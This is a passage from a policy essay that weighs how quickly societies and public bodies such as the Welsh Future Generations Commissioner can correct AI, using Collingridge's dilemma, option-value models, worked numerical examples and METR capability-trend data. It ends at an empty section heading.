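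In a 1992 book, Collingridge added that groups with different interests should share power, each with a veto. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his advice, because a group could use its veto to block the correction of a bad project as well as the project itself. With a veto, the Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives for gasoline, could have blocked the 1973 US rules that reduced lead in gasoline.

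### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Decision theorists often picture a choice as a table. Each row is an option, each column is a way the world might turn out, and each cell holds the result. Under risk, people know all the columns and can give each a probability, as an insurer can with house fires. Under uncertainty, they know the columns but not the probabilities. Under ignorance, they don't know all the columns. The first sellers of CFCs, for example, didn't know that CFCs could damage the ozone layer.

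Collingridge thought flexibility was useful when a technology's effects are unknown because people can judge how flexible a technology is from the technology alone. For example, they can tell without forecasting electricity demand that a reactor takes many years to build and is useless until it is finished.

Croy accepts that corrigibility matters but thinks this argument fails. Flexibility usually costs money, as Collingridge himself said, so somebody has to decide how much of it to buy. That decision depends on how likely and how bad mistakes will be, which people acting under ignorance don't know. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody expected the pollution or had the means to measure it. The mistakes may also turn out to be trivial. When a problem is urgent, as with the search for a cure for AIDS, a faster, less flexible approach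 can be reasonable.

Croy also objects to the advice to keep options open. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and people can't tell which ones are worth keeping without some ability to predict. He proposes, more modestly, that where people know almost nothing, they should pursue several different lines of development and make sure that some of them are corrigible.

Collingridge has a partial reply, which Genus and Stirling draw out. People who know nothing about a particular technology may still know a good deal about technologies of its kind. Large, inflexible projects have gone wrong often enough to justify some suspicion of the next one. This seems right, but while it lets people rank two designs by how easy they would be to correct, it doesn't help them decide whether the easier one is worth paying an extra 10% or an extra 200% for.

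### Option value

Economists can say how to decide before a technology's effects are known, provided they know which effects are possible and how probable each one is. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, studied choices in which one option is irreversible and people expect to learn more later. They found that the reversible option has extra value because it lets people use what they learn. Environmental economists call this quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea that depends on people disliking risk. It is called option value here.

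The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that a government can keep or clear for farmland. The government knows what the crops will be worth, but not whether the forest contains something valuable, such as useful genetic material. Clearing the forest at once would rule out keeping it later. If the government waits and learns that the forest is valuable, keeping it for good brings a total of 320 and clearing it brings 140. If it learns that the forest is ordinary, keeping it brings 60 and clearing it still brings 140. A government that waits will therefore end up with 320 or 140, while one that committed at the start to keeping the forest forever would get 320 or 60.

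An ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares clearing the forest now with keeping it forever. It leaves out the option of keeping it for now and deciding later, so it makes clearing look better than it is. Including that option matters even to a government that cares only about the average result, regardless of risk.

Option value exists only if people learn something before they have to choose. The OECD states that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

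There are few good estimates of how large option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified keeping more forest, but mattered much less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the cost of committing at once, instead of learning for another year, was more than 75% of what they were willing to pay for cleaner water. The survey was small, and the two results don't suggest any general rule.

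### A worked example

Suppose a government can allow either full or limited use of a new technology in the first of two periods. Full use yields a benefit of 10 and limited use yields 6. The technology has a 0.2 probability of proving harmful in the second period, in which case keeping it would bring a net loss of 50. Withdrawing it then brings a loss of 40 after full use, because so many other things have come to depend on it, but only 5 after limited use. A withdrawn technology yields no benefit in that period. If it proves harmless, everyone can use it fully in the second period, and it yields 10 whatever the government chose earlier.

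The expected value of each choice is its first-period benefit, plus 0.8 times the benefit if harmless, minus 0.2 times the cost of withdrawal:

Full use: 10 + 8 − 8 = 10

Limited use: 6 + 8 − 1 = 13

Limited use is better by 3, even though there is an 80% chance that the caution will be unnecessary, because entrenchment makes it harder to withdraw the technology after full use. If withdrawal after full use meant a loss of only 25, both choices would be worth 13, and with any smaller loss, full use would be better.

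Now suppose that no institution can act in the second period. The technology spreads whether or not it is harmful, and a harmful one brings the full loss of 50. Since 0.2 × 50 is 10, the values become:

Full use: 10 + 8 − 10 = 8

Limited use: 6 + 8 − 10 = 4

Limited use is now worse by 4, the benefit the government gave up in the first period. Restraint would have reduced the loss from withdrawing the technology, but nobody was able to withdraw it.

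Most governments are somewhere between these extremes. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is harmful, and *q* the probability that somebody withdraws a harmful technology in time. Limited use is then better if

4 < *p* × *q* × 35,

where 4 is the benefit given up at the start and 35 is what restraint saves on withdrawal (40 minus 5). With *p* at 0.2, *q* has to be more than four-sevenths, or about 57%. A government with an even chance of acting in time would do better to allow full use.

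A slow government could try to become faster rather than take this as advice to be reckless. In the example, raising *q* from 0.5 to 1 adds 4.5 to the value of limited use but only 1 to the value of full use, so a government that intends to be cautious gains more from becoming faster than one that doesn't. In the first section's terms, restraint postpones entrenchment (*E*), but that helps only if the time to act (*L*) is short enough for the government to use the extra time.

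Early caution is therefore worthwhile only if someone can respond in time, at least when its only purpose is to keep an option open. Caution can also reduce the harm itself. If the loss from a harmful technology were less than 30 after limited use, for example because it had reached fewer places, limited use would be the better choice even if nobody ever acted.

### Should societies adopt AI slowly?

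Economists have built several models of this kind for AI. The models differ on whether caution means going slowly, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn of a harm.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, it does damage in every sector that uses it, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Each sector that has adopted it may also be unable to switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

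People in this model learn about the danger only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes them a little more confident that none is coming. A planner who wants the best result for society lets a sector adopt the new technology once

this year's gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × the loss from being stuck with it.

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology would eventually cause a disaster, *λ* is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would occur, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Since *μ* falls each year and the gain grows, every sector eventually adopts, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption starts slowly and usually speeds up.

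In a numerical illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% initial probability of disaster and a 50% chance of being stuck. If a disaster is coming, the average wait for it is 20 years. Damage ranges from one to five times what a sector produces. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60.

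Faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. The damage it could do grows with its abilities, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them. In sectors where the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster improvement instead favours faster adoption.

The direction of these results is more believable than the number of years. In the illustration, the new technology starts out exactly as productive as the old one and pulls ahead by only 0.6% or 1.8% a year, so there is little to gain from adopting it early even if it is perfectly safe. The 60-year figure also depends heavily on the discount rate, the 4% annual rate at which the model reduces the value of later benefits and losses. At that rate, damage that grows forever is worth about 71 times its first year's amount if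 it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 times if it grows by 3.8%. A small change in the discount rate or the growth rate of damage would therefore change the answer a great deal. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions and say the values are hugely uncertain.

A more robust result is that private firms adopt a new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt its uses in the wrong order, since the most harmful uses can be among the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is a social media platform that makes money from disinformation.

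### Learning by using

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people learn about AI's harms only by adopting it, not by waiting. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted, so if AI is harmful, full adoption is certain to reveal it.

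Suppose full use brings a benefit of 10 in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 30. If people could learn nothing, they should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below one third. Now suppose they can learn from use and can easily reverse it. At a probability of 0.4, full use in the first period has an expected loss of 2. But by the second period they know whether AI is harmful, drop it if it is, and otherwise gain 10, which is worth 6 on average. Trying it is worthwhile, and remains so up to a probability of one half if they value both periods equally. (Gans's manuscript has a wrong sign in the general formula, which makes this limit look higher. The figure of one half follows from his payoffs.)

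If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use can make partial adoption the best choice. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 0.3 should adopt fully if nothing can be learned, but only about 58% in the first period if use brings knowledge. A planner who puts it at 0.35 should adopt nothing if nothing can be learned, but about 46% as an experiment if use brings knowledge. Only mild pessimists should experiment in this way, since at a probability of 0.4 the best choice is to adopt nothing even if use would bring knowledge.

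Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" because it supposes that people can discover the harm without putting the technology into use. The table gives his comparison of the two kinds of learning. An optimist here is someone who, before learning anything, expects the benefits to exceed the damage.

| How people learn | Effect on early adoption if reversible | Effect on early adoption if irreversible |
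|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory, or as time passes | None | Slower for an optimist, none for a pessimist |

The better assumption depends on the harm. Researchers can often discover that a drug is poisonous before anyone sells it. It will be harder to discover in a laboratory how AI affects schools, because teachers and pupils change how they work once they have it. Gans points out that AI might discourage pupils at first and later give them better teaching.

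However, Gans's model overstates how much we learn from using a technology. The American authorities learned very little from decades of leaded petrol, because its sellers paid for the research. Use produces evidence of harm only if someone independent collects it. Gans also assumes a single planner who can stop a harmful technology between one period and the next, so in the worked example's terms his reversible case sets *q* at 1.

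Waiting doesn't guarantee knowledge either. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) studies proposals to slow the most advanced AI companies so that safety research can catch up. In his model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In his main scenario, research has to halve the danger almost six times. This would take about 17 months even if a company used all its computing power for it, and the deadline allows only 30 months for all the company's work. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. The inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

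A sensible compromise is to use a technology on a small scale first. Gans recommends this in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a newspaper-style commentary in which he prefers small experiments to a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a two-stage rule in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A regulator first decides whether to let a developer release an AI system at once or to require a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator decides whether to allow the system's release or withdraw it. They argue that a tax on expected harm would work less well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe.

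Small trials, like Lindblom's small steps, don't reveal harms that appear only on a large scale. If one town had tried out CFC refrigerators in 1930, the residents would have found them excellent. The damage came from the total amount of CFCs released worldwide.

### Where the method fails

Calculating option value requires a probability of harm, and for a new technology people often have no good way to choose one. Sometimes they only need to know whether it is above a threshold. In the worked example, if the government is sure it can act in time, limited use is better whenever the probability of harm is above 4/35, or about 11%. Officials who can't say whether the probability is 20% or 40% can still choose limited use, because both are well above 11%. But if some experts say 2% and others 30%, the calculation doesn't settle the choice, because they disagree about whether the probability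 is above the threshold.

Another approach is to look for a rule that does tolerably well in the worst case. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that learns partly by expanding a technology and partly by waiting. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how much it cares about harm to others. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from a speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar answer, a fixed tax on risky research and a hard limit on experiments.

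Another attraction of the speed limit is that a regulator following it never has a reason to abandon it halfway. But the guarantee covers less than it seems to, because the regulator in the model still begins with a probability that the technology is bad and knows what good and bad would mean. Koh and Sanguanmoo deal with uncertainty about how people learn, but they do not fill in Collingridge's missing columns. They also leave open who should set the limit and how to enforce it.

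Under real ignorance, nobody would have listed the loss of 50 in the worked example as a possible outcome. Decision-makers could at most follow Collingridge's preference for low fixed costs, short lead times and people who look for mistakes, with no way to calculate how much to spend on them.

The method also fails when a harm cannot be undone. Restraint was worthwhile in the example because withdrawing the technology after limited use caused little loss. If even limited use did lasting damage, so that withdrawal meant a loss of 40 either way, restraint would not reduce that loss, and full use would be better than limited use whenever the technology was worth using at all. The sensible choice might well be not to use it, but people would have to decide that before the first use, relying on the kind of forecast that Collingridge distrusted. If a technology killed everyone, nobody would be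 left to learn from the mistake. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost output, and they acknowledge that this may not suit existential risk.

"Irreversible" is also an imprecise word. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. It is more useful to ask how much of an effect would fade or could be repaired, and how difficult or expensive the repair would be. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree in this way, and adds that people who wait sometimes lose an opportunity permanently.

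Waiting can itself be irreversible. In the OECD's example of climate change, a government that cuts emissions spends money it cannot recover if warming turns out to be mild, while a government that waits allows warming it cannot reverse. Both choices have option value, and one has to estimate both to know which is greater. Climate change is also a hard case for Collingridge, who preferred small steps. Genus and Stirling concede that this preference is in tension with the need for urgent change on a very large scale, even though small steps can sometimes add up.

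These calculations add up gains and losses as though they all belonged to one person. This is a particular problem for anyone speaking for future generations, because the people who enjoy a technology's early benefits may be dead before others suffer the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman's model also works only if the discount rate is higher than the new technology's growth rate, since otherwise the total value of the future is infinite. Someone who thinks a harm matters just as much when it falls on people born later, and so refuses to discount it, could not use their formula.

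## How fast is AI changing, and how hard is it already to change?

AI changes at several speeds. Developers release a noticeably better model every few months, but firms take years to work out how to use it, and the power stations that supply the data centres can run for decades. A public body may be too slow to keep up with new models but still quick enough to influence the data centres and power stations.

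### How METR measures capability

The best-known measure of AI's capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do them to see how long each task takes. It then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

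Let *t* be the time a person needs for a task and *h* the model's time horizon. METR fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *β* measures how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose *h* is eight hours and *β* is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour one.

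The time horizon measures only how difficult a task is, METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but people often mistake it for how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people do. The people are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

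When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster lately, though how much faster depends partly on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the latest doubling time is 3.6 months and that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

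Even specialists have found this hard to predict. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. By March METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, though this was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The November estimate of a working week is near the top of her original range, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

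### Five years of doubling

Suppose a public body reviews AI every five years, or 60 months. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(60/*d*) between reviews.

| Doubling time | Doublings in five years | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.6 | about 380 times |
| 4 months | 15 | about 33,000 times |
| 3.6 months | 16.7 | about 104,000 times |

If we start with tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, doubling their length every seven months would lead to tasks of more than seven working years, and doubling it every four months would lead to tasks of about 650 working years. Nobody has tasks that long to test a model on, so either METR would have to abandon the measure or the trend would have to break well before the second review.

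A small error in the doubling time becomes a large error in predicted growth over five years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, which is reassuring for the trend so far. But if the true doubling time were 10% above or below four months, AI's five-year growth would be about 13,000-fold or about 104,000-fold. Over a single year, even doubling times as different as seven months and 3.6 months give about threefold and tenfold growth. A body that reviews AI annually can therefore manage with a much worse forecast than one that reviews it every five years.

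### What the numbers leave out

The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, which now matter most. The collection METR used in early 2026 included 31 tasks longer than eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of these and had estimated the times for the rest.

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either, so a model with a horizon 33,000 times as long would not be 33,000 times as capable or dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing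 measure of AI has units of constant size, as a thermometer does.

Exam scores have this problem too, and they also have a ceiling. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of difficult academic questions with answers that a computer can check. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported that every model tested scored below 10%. Those scores were low partly by design, because the compilers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, which is still a remarkable rise in 22 months. But a high score shows that a model can answer hard questions whose answers are already known, and is weak evidence of whether it can choose a question worth asking.

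Models do worse on tasks that nobody has prepared for them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

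The gap is wider when people need reliable results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with an extrapolation of METR's chart. On the extrapolation, the best model in September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. An agent that finishes nearly half of its three-hour tasks but reaches 80% only on 12-minute ones is presumably failing for reasons that have little to do with length.

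Naam's comparison is less damaging to METR than his title suggests, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. He derived that figure from a different index of capability. Some of the tasks inside OpenAI may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. But other tests also found that models fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for employees. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

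AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR examined confidential evidence from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase.

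Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the company had made cuts. This is much better than the arrangement under which Robert Kehoe studied leaded petrol, because METR is a separate organisation and can report what is missing. But outsiders still can't check one of the most important estimates of how fast AI is advancing.

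### Adoption, buildings and law

People have taken up AI quickly. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, a little over three years after releasing it. Firms have been slower, and in early 2026 fewer than one in five American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. A person can try a chatbot in an afternoon, but a firm has to retrain staff and decide who is responsible when the system makes a mistake.

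A data centre usually takes one to three years to build, though in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed one in an old factory in Memphis in about four months. Adding the power supply can take longer. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a grid connection. Contracts to buy power can last much longer than that. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner will restart.

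The speed of AI lawmaking varies considerably. American legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills in a few years, as Carvão and colleagues note, but few have passed. California's SB 53, which Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) mention in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, places obligations on developers of the most capable models. It became law about nine months after it was introduced, and about 20 months after its sponsor introduced a broader 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

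Governments can also undo AI rules. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

| Part of AI | Time for a large change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Months | Time horizon doubles in about 3.6 months |
| Use by individuals | A few years | Over 900 million weekly ChatGPT users by early 2026 |
| Use by firms | Years, perhaps decades | Fewer than one in five American firms in early 2026 |
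| Data centres and power | Years to build, decades in use | A 20-year contract for nuclear electricity |
| Law | Months to several years | About 20 months for California, counting the failed bill |

If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about 47-fold during California's 20 months. The share of firms using AI would change far less, so a law about how employers use AI is more likely to arrive in time than a law about what models can do.

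### Do organisations set the pace?

Some researchers think the slower changes in the table matter most. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect models to keep improving quickly and consider AI transformative, but they argue that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs sooner while clinical trials still take years. They would study how to make the trials faster rather than simply accept such obstacles.

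The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange buildings designed around a single steam engine. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks a computer can mark and those on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

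The figures for firms and the disappointing results on real work both support this view, which is fairly good news for a slow public body. If employers and schools adopt AI over 20 years, entrenchment (*E*) comes later, and a government that needs three years to act may have time to change course. Any harm that appears only with wide use would also become clear later, but there would still be more time between that point and entrenchment than if adoption were faster.

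Slow adoption helps much less where one user can do serious damage, because a criminal can use a model to break into computers without first reorganising a company. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that worries about cybersecurity after Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview were starting to change attitudes to AI regulation by mid-2026.

Adoption is also fastest in the firms that build AI. Udinmwen reports that some leading researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. Those firms have the strongest reasons to remove obstacles to adoption, and any success in doing so helps them build the next model. Organisational inertia in hospitals would not slow this, so the argument from inertia is more convincing about AI's effects on society than about how fast AI itself develops.

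### How entrenched is AI?

People can give up a particular AI product more easily than they can give up AI. Chatbots work in much the same way, so someone unhappy with one can switch to another in minutes. But users can also become attached to a single model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Their attachment delayed the model's retirement from ChatGPT by about six months, to February 2026.

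Automated systems are harder to remove from public offices. Eguiluz and colleagues argue that once these systems become part of an institution's infrastructure, they are hard to scrutinise and change. But one of their own cases shows that correction is possible, though slow. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI, whose legal basis dated from 2014, to look for welfare fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In 2020 a court ruled that SyRI violated human rights. The government did not appeal, and the system ended. (Eguiluz and colleagues say the government resigned because of the ruling, but it resigned over a separate scandal about childcare benefits.)

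Investment probably entrenches AI more than habit does. In February 2026 Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending that year, much of it for AI. In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion of financing, most of it debt, for one data-centre site in Louisiana. If a government later restricted the most profitable uses of AI, lenders and pension funds could lose money as well as Meta, so they too would have reason to object.

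Some of this spending is easier to change than the rest. Companies usually write off AI chips over five or six years, so they have to keep deciding whether to buy more. Buildings and power lines last far longer, but other industries can use some of them. American utilities dropped or deferred dozens of reactors in the 1970s when borrowing became expensive. A fall in AI companies' share prices might likewise stop projects that no regulator could have stopped, though it would be a very blunt form of control.

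Competition puts whoever shows restraint first at a disadvantage. Carvão and colleagues write that AI is seen in American politics as a race for economic and geopolitical supremacy, and that scepticism can seem unpatriotic. Governments' attitudes have also changed quickly. Chesterman recalls that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain was about AI safety, while many who attended its 2025 successor thought it was more like a trade show. Within a few months of the 2025 summit, Britain and the United States had both renamed their AI safety institutes.

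He also points out that a few companies decide what to build and when to release it, while states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. This concentration is dangerous in some ways, but it makes late control more feasible. Governments were able to phase out CFCs partly because few companies made them. If a handful of AI developers agreed to a change, or a government with power over their chips required one, most of the world's best models would change.

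Open-weight models are the exception. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and some developers publish them so that anyone with suitable computers can run the model. The developer can't recall them afterwards. Weights can also leak. In 2023, Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and someone posted them online within about a week. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, often very cheaply.

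Open models tend to trail the best closed ones by months. Suppose a closed model has a dangerous ability and open models match it nine months later. *E* for that ability is then at most nine months away, and a government that needs 20 months to pass a law will be too late to keep the ability out of circulation. The government may still be able to reduce the harm, for instance by helping hospitals secure their computers. Published weights also have a benefit, because independent researchers can study them without a company's permission and may find a problem sooner.

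### What is still cheap to change

The company that runs a closed model can change it for all users at once. Within days, it can alter the model's instructions, limit who has access, or return to an earlier version. Car makers in 1970 had no comparable way to correct cars already on the road. In Collingridge's terms, the control cost is low, provided the company wants to make the change or someone can require it to.

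Other choices are easy only until a certain date. A council can attach conditions to a data centre much more easily before construction than after. When a ministry first signs a contract for a system, it can insist on the right to inspect the system and to leave without penalty. A school can preserve its ability to go back by continuing to set some work without AI. If it stops teaching a skill, it may have nobody left to teach it in ten years.

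Companies, councils and purchasing departments make most of these choices, so a body that only advises a national government may have little influence over them. It also has to know about the choices before they are made, because the contract may be several years old by the time a public debate begins.

### How much evidence should policy wait for?

Nearly a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025). Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, particularly if AI's capabilities rise suddenly.

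The problem with AI closely resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but the evidence also goes out of date. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster is a reason to think the technology is safe. With AI, such a year is less reassuring because people will be using different systems the next year. A two-year study may produce a sound result about a system that hardly anyone still uses.

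In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against demanding too much evidence before regulating, because a high standard systematically neglects risks that are difficult to study, even though it sounds neutral. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more evidence in order to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 aims for such rules, including better documentation of AI systems and more access for outside researchers.

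Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), put more weight on scientific understanding and systematic analysis as the basis for policy. But the two papers largely agree that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for example by encouraging tests before release and protecting independent researchers who look for faults. California's SB 53 is mostly a law of this kind, since it requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. If a similar rule had applied to the evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic, officials could at least have seen that evidence, even though the public could not.

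They differ more over what to do in the meantime. It is reasonable to want good evidence before banning a useful product, because a ban immediately deprives people of it and the fear may be mistaken. But for some harms, the only conclusive evidence would be the disaster itself, so anyone who insists on conclusive evidence has in effect decided not to act beforehand, however likely the disaster is.

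A single standard of evidence for all AI policy therefore makes little sense. How much a government needs to know before adopting a measure should depend on how much of a burden the measure imposes and whether it can be reversed. A plausible worry is enough to justify a reporting rule, which imposes little burden and can be repealed. Publishing the weights of a very capable model can't be undone, whereas a developer that withholds them can still publish them later, though the delay does some harm to researchers and small firms. For the most capable models, it is fair to ask the developer for evidence of safety before release, rather than ask everyone else for evidence of harm afterwards.

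## How long do future-generations bodies take to act?

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales can issue a public statement in a day. But his main report appears only every four or five years, and ministers can then take another 18 months to bring it into their plans. Most similar bodies elsewhere also combine a slow formal cycle with quicker channels that have less influence.

### The timetable in the Welsh Act

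The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* ties most of its deadlines to elections to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Ministers have six months after an election to publish their well-being objectives, the aims they will pursue until the next one. Within twelve months of the election, they must also publish a future trends report, which predicts how the country's economy, society, environment and culture are likely to change. The Future Generations Commissioner then consults widely and publishes a Future Generations Report on what public bodies should do better. This report must appear at least a year before the next election, which gives parties time to use it in their manifestos.

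The Senedd has moved to four-year terms, and the third Future Generations Report is due in 2029, according to *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales for the government that took office after the May 2026 election. People often describe the reporting cycle as five-yearly because the first two reports came out in 2020 and 2025.

Suppose a new problem came to light in May 2025, just after the second report. The next report need not appear until spring 2029, and ministers need not take it into account until they set new objectives in November 2030, so five and a half years could pass without anyone missing a deadline.

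The predictions can also be out of date by the time the Commissioner uses them. He must take the latest official future trends report into account. For his 2025 report, the latest one was from 2021, more than three years earlier and before OpenAI released ChatGPT, though he was free to use newer evidence as well.

Local plans follow a separate timetable. Each area has a public services board that includes the council, the health board, the fire service and the environmental regulator. According to *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* (Minnis, 2026), a briefing from the Senedd's research service, each board must publish a plan within a year of local elections. The next local elections are in 2027, so a recommendation from April 2025 might not get into a local plan until 2028.

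The Commissioner's strongest power is to conduct a formal review of a public body, which he can do at any time under section 20 of the Act. He can require the body to give him information, and it must take all reasonable steps to follow his recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of dealing with the problem. Either way, it must publish its response. The Act sets no deadline for finishing a review or responding to one.

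This duty to respond covers only recommendations from a formal review. Ministers and other public bodies must take the Future Generations Report into account when they set their objectives, but the Act doesn't oblige them to answer it point by point, and any date the Commissioner gives them for a reply is a request.

A Commissioner serves seven years, which is longer than a Senedd term and gives them some independence from the government that appointed them. But the Commissioner's term doesn't align well with the reporting schedule. Sophie Howe, who held the post from 2016 to 2023, produced one Future Generations Report. Her successor, Derek Walker, will produce two, but his term ends less than a year after the second is due, so the next Commissioner will have to do most of the work of getting public bodies to act on it.

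### What happened to the 2025 report

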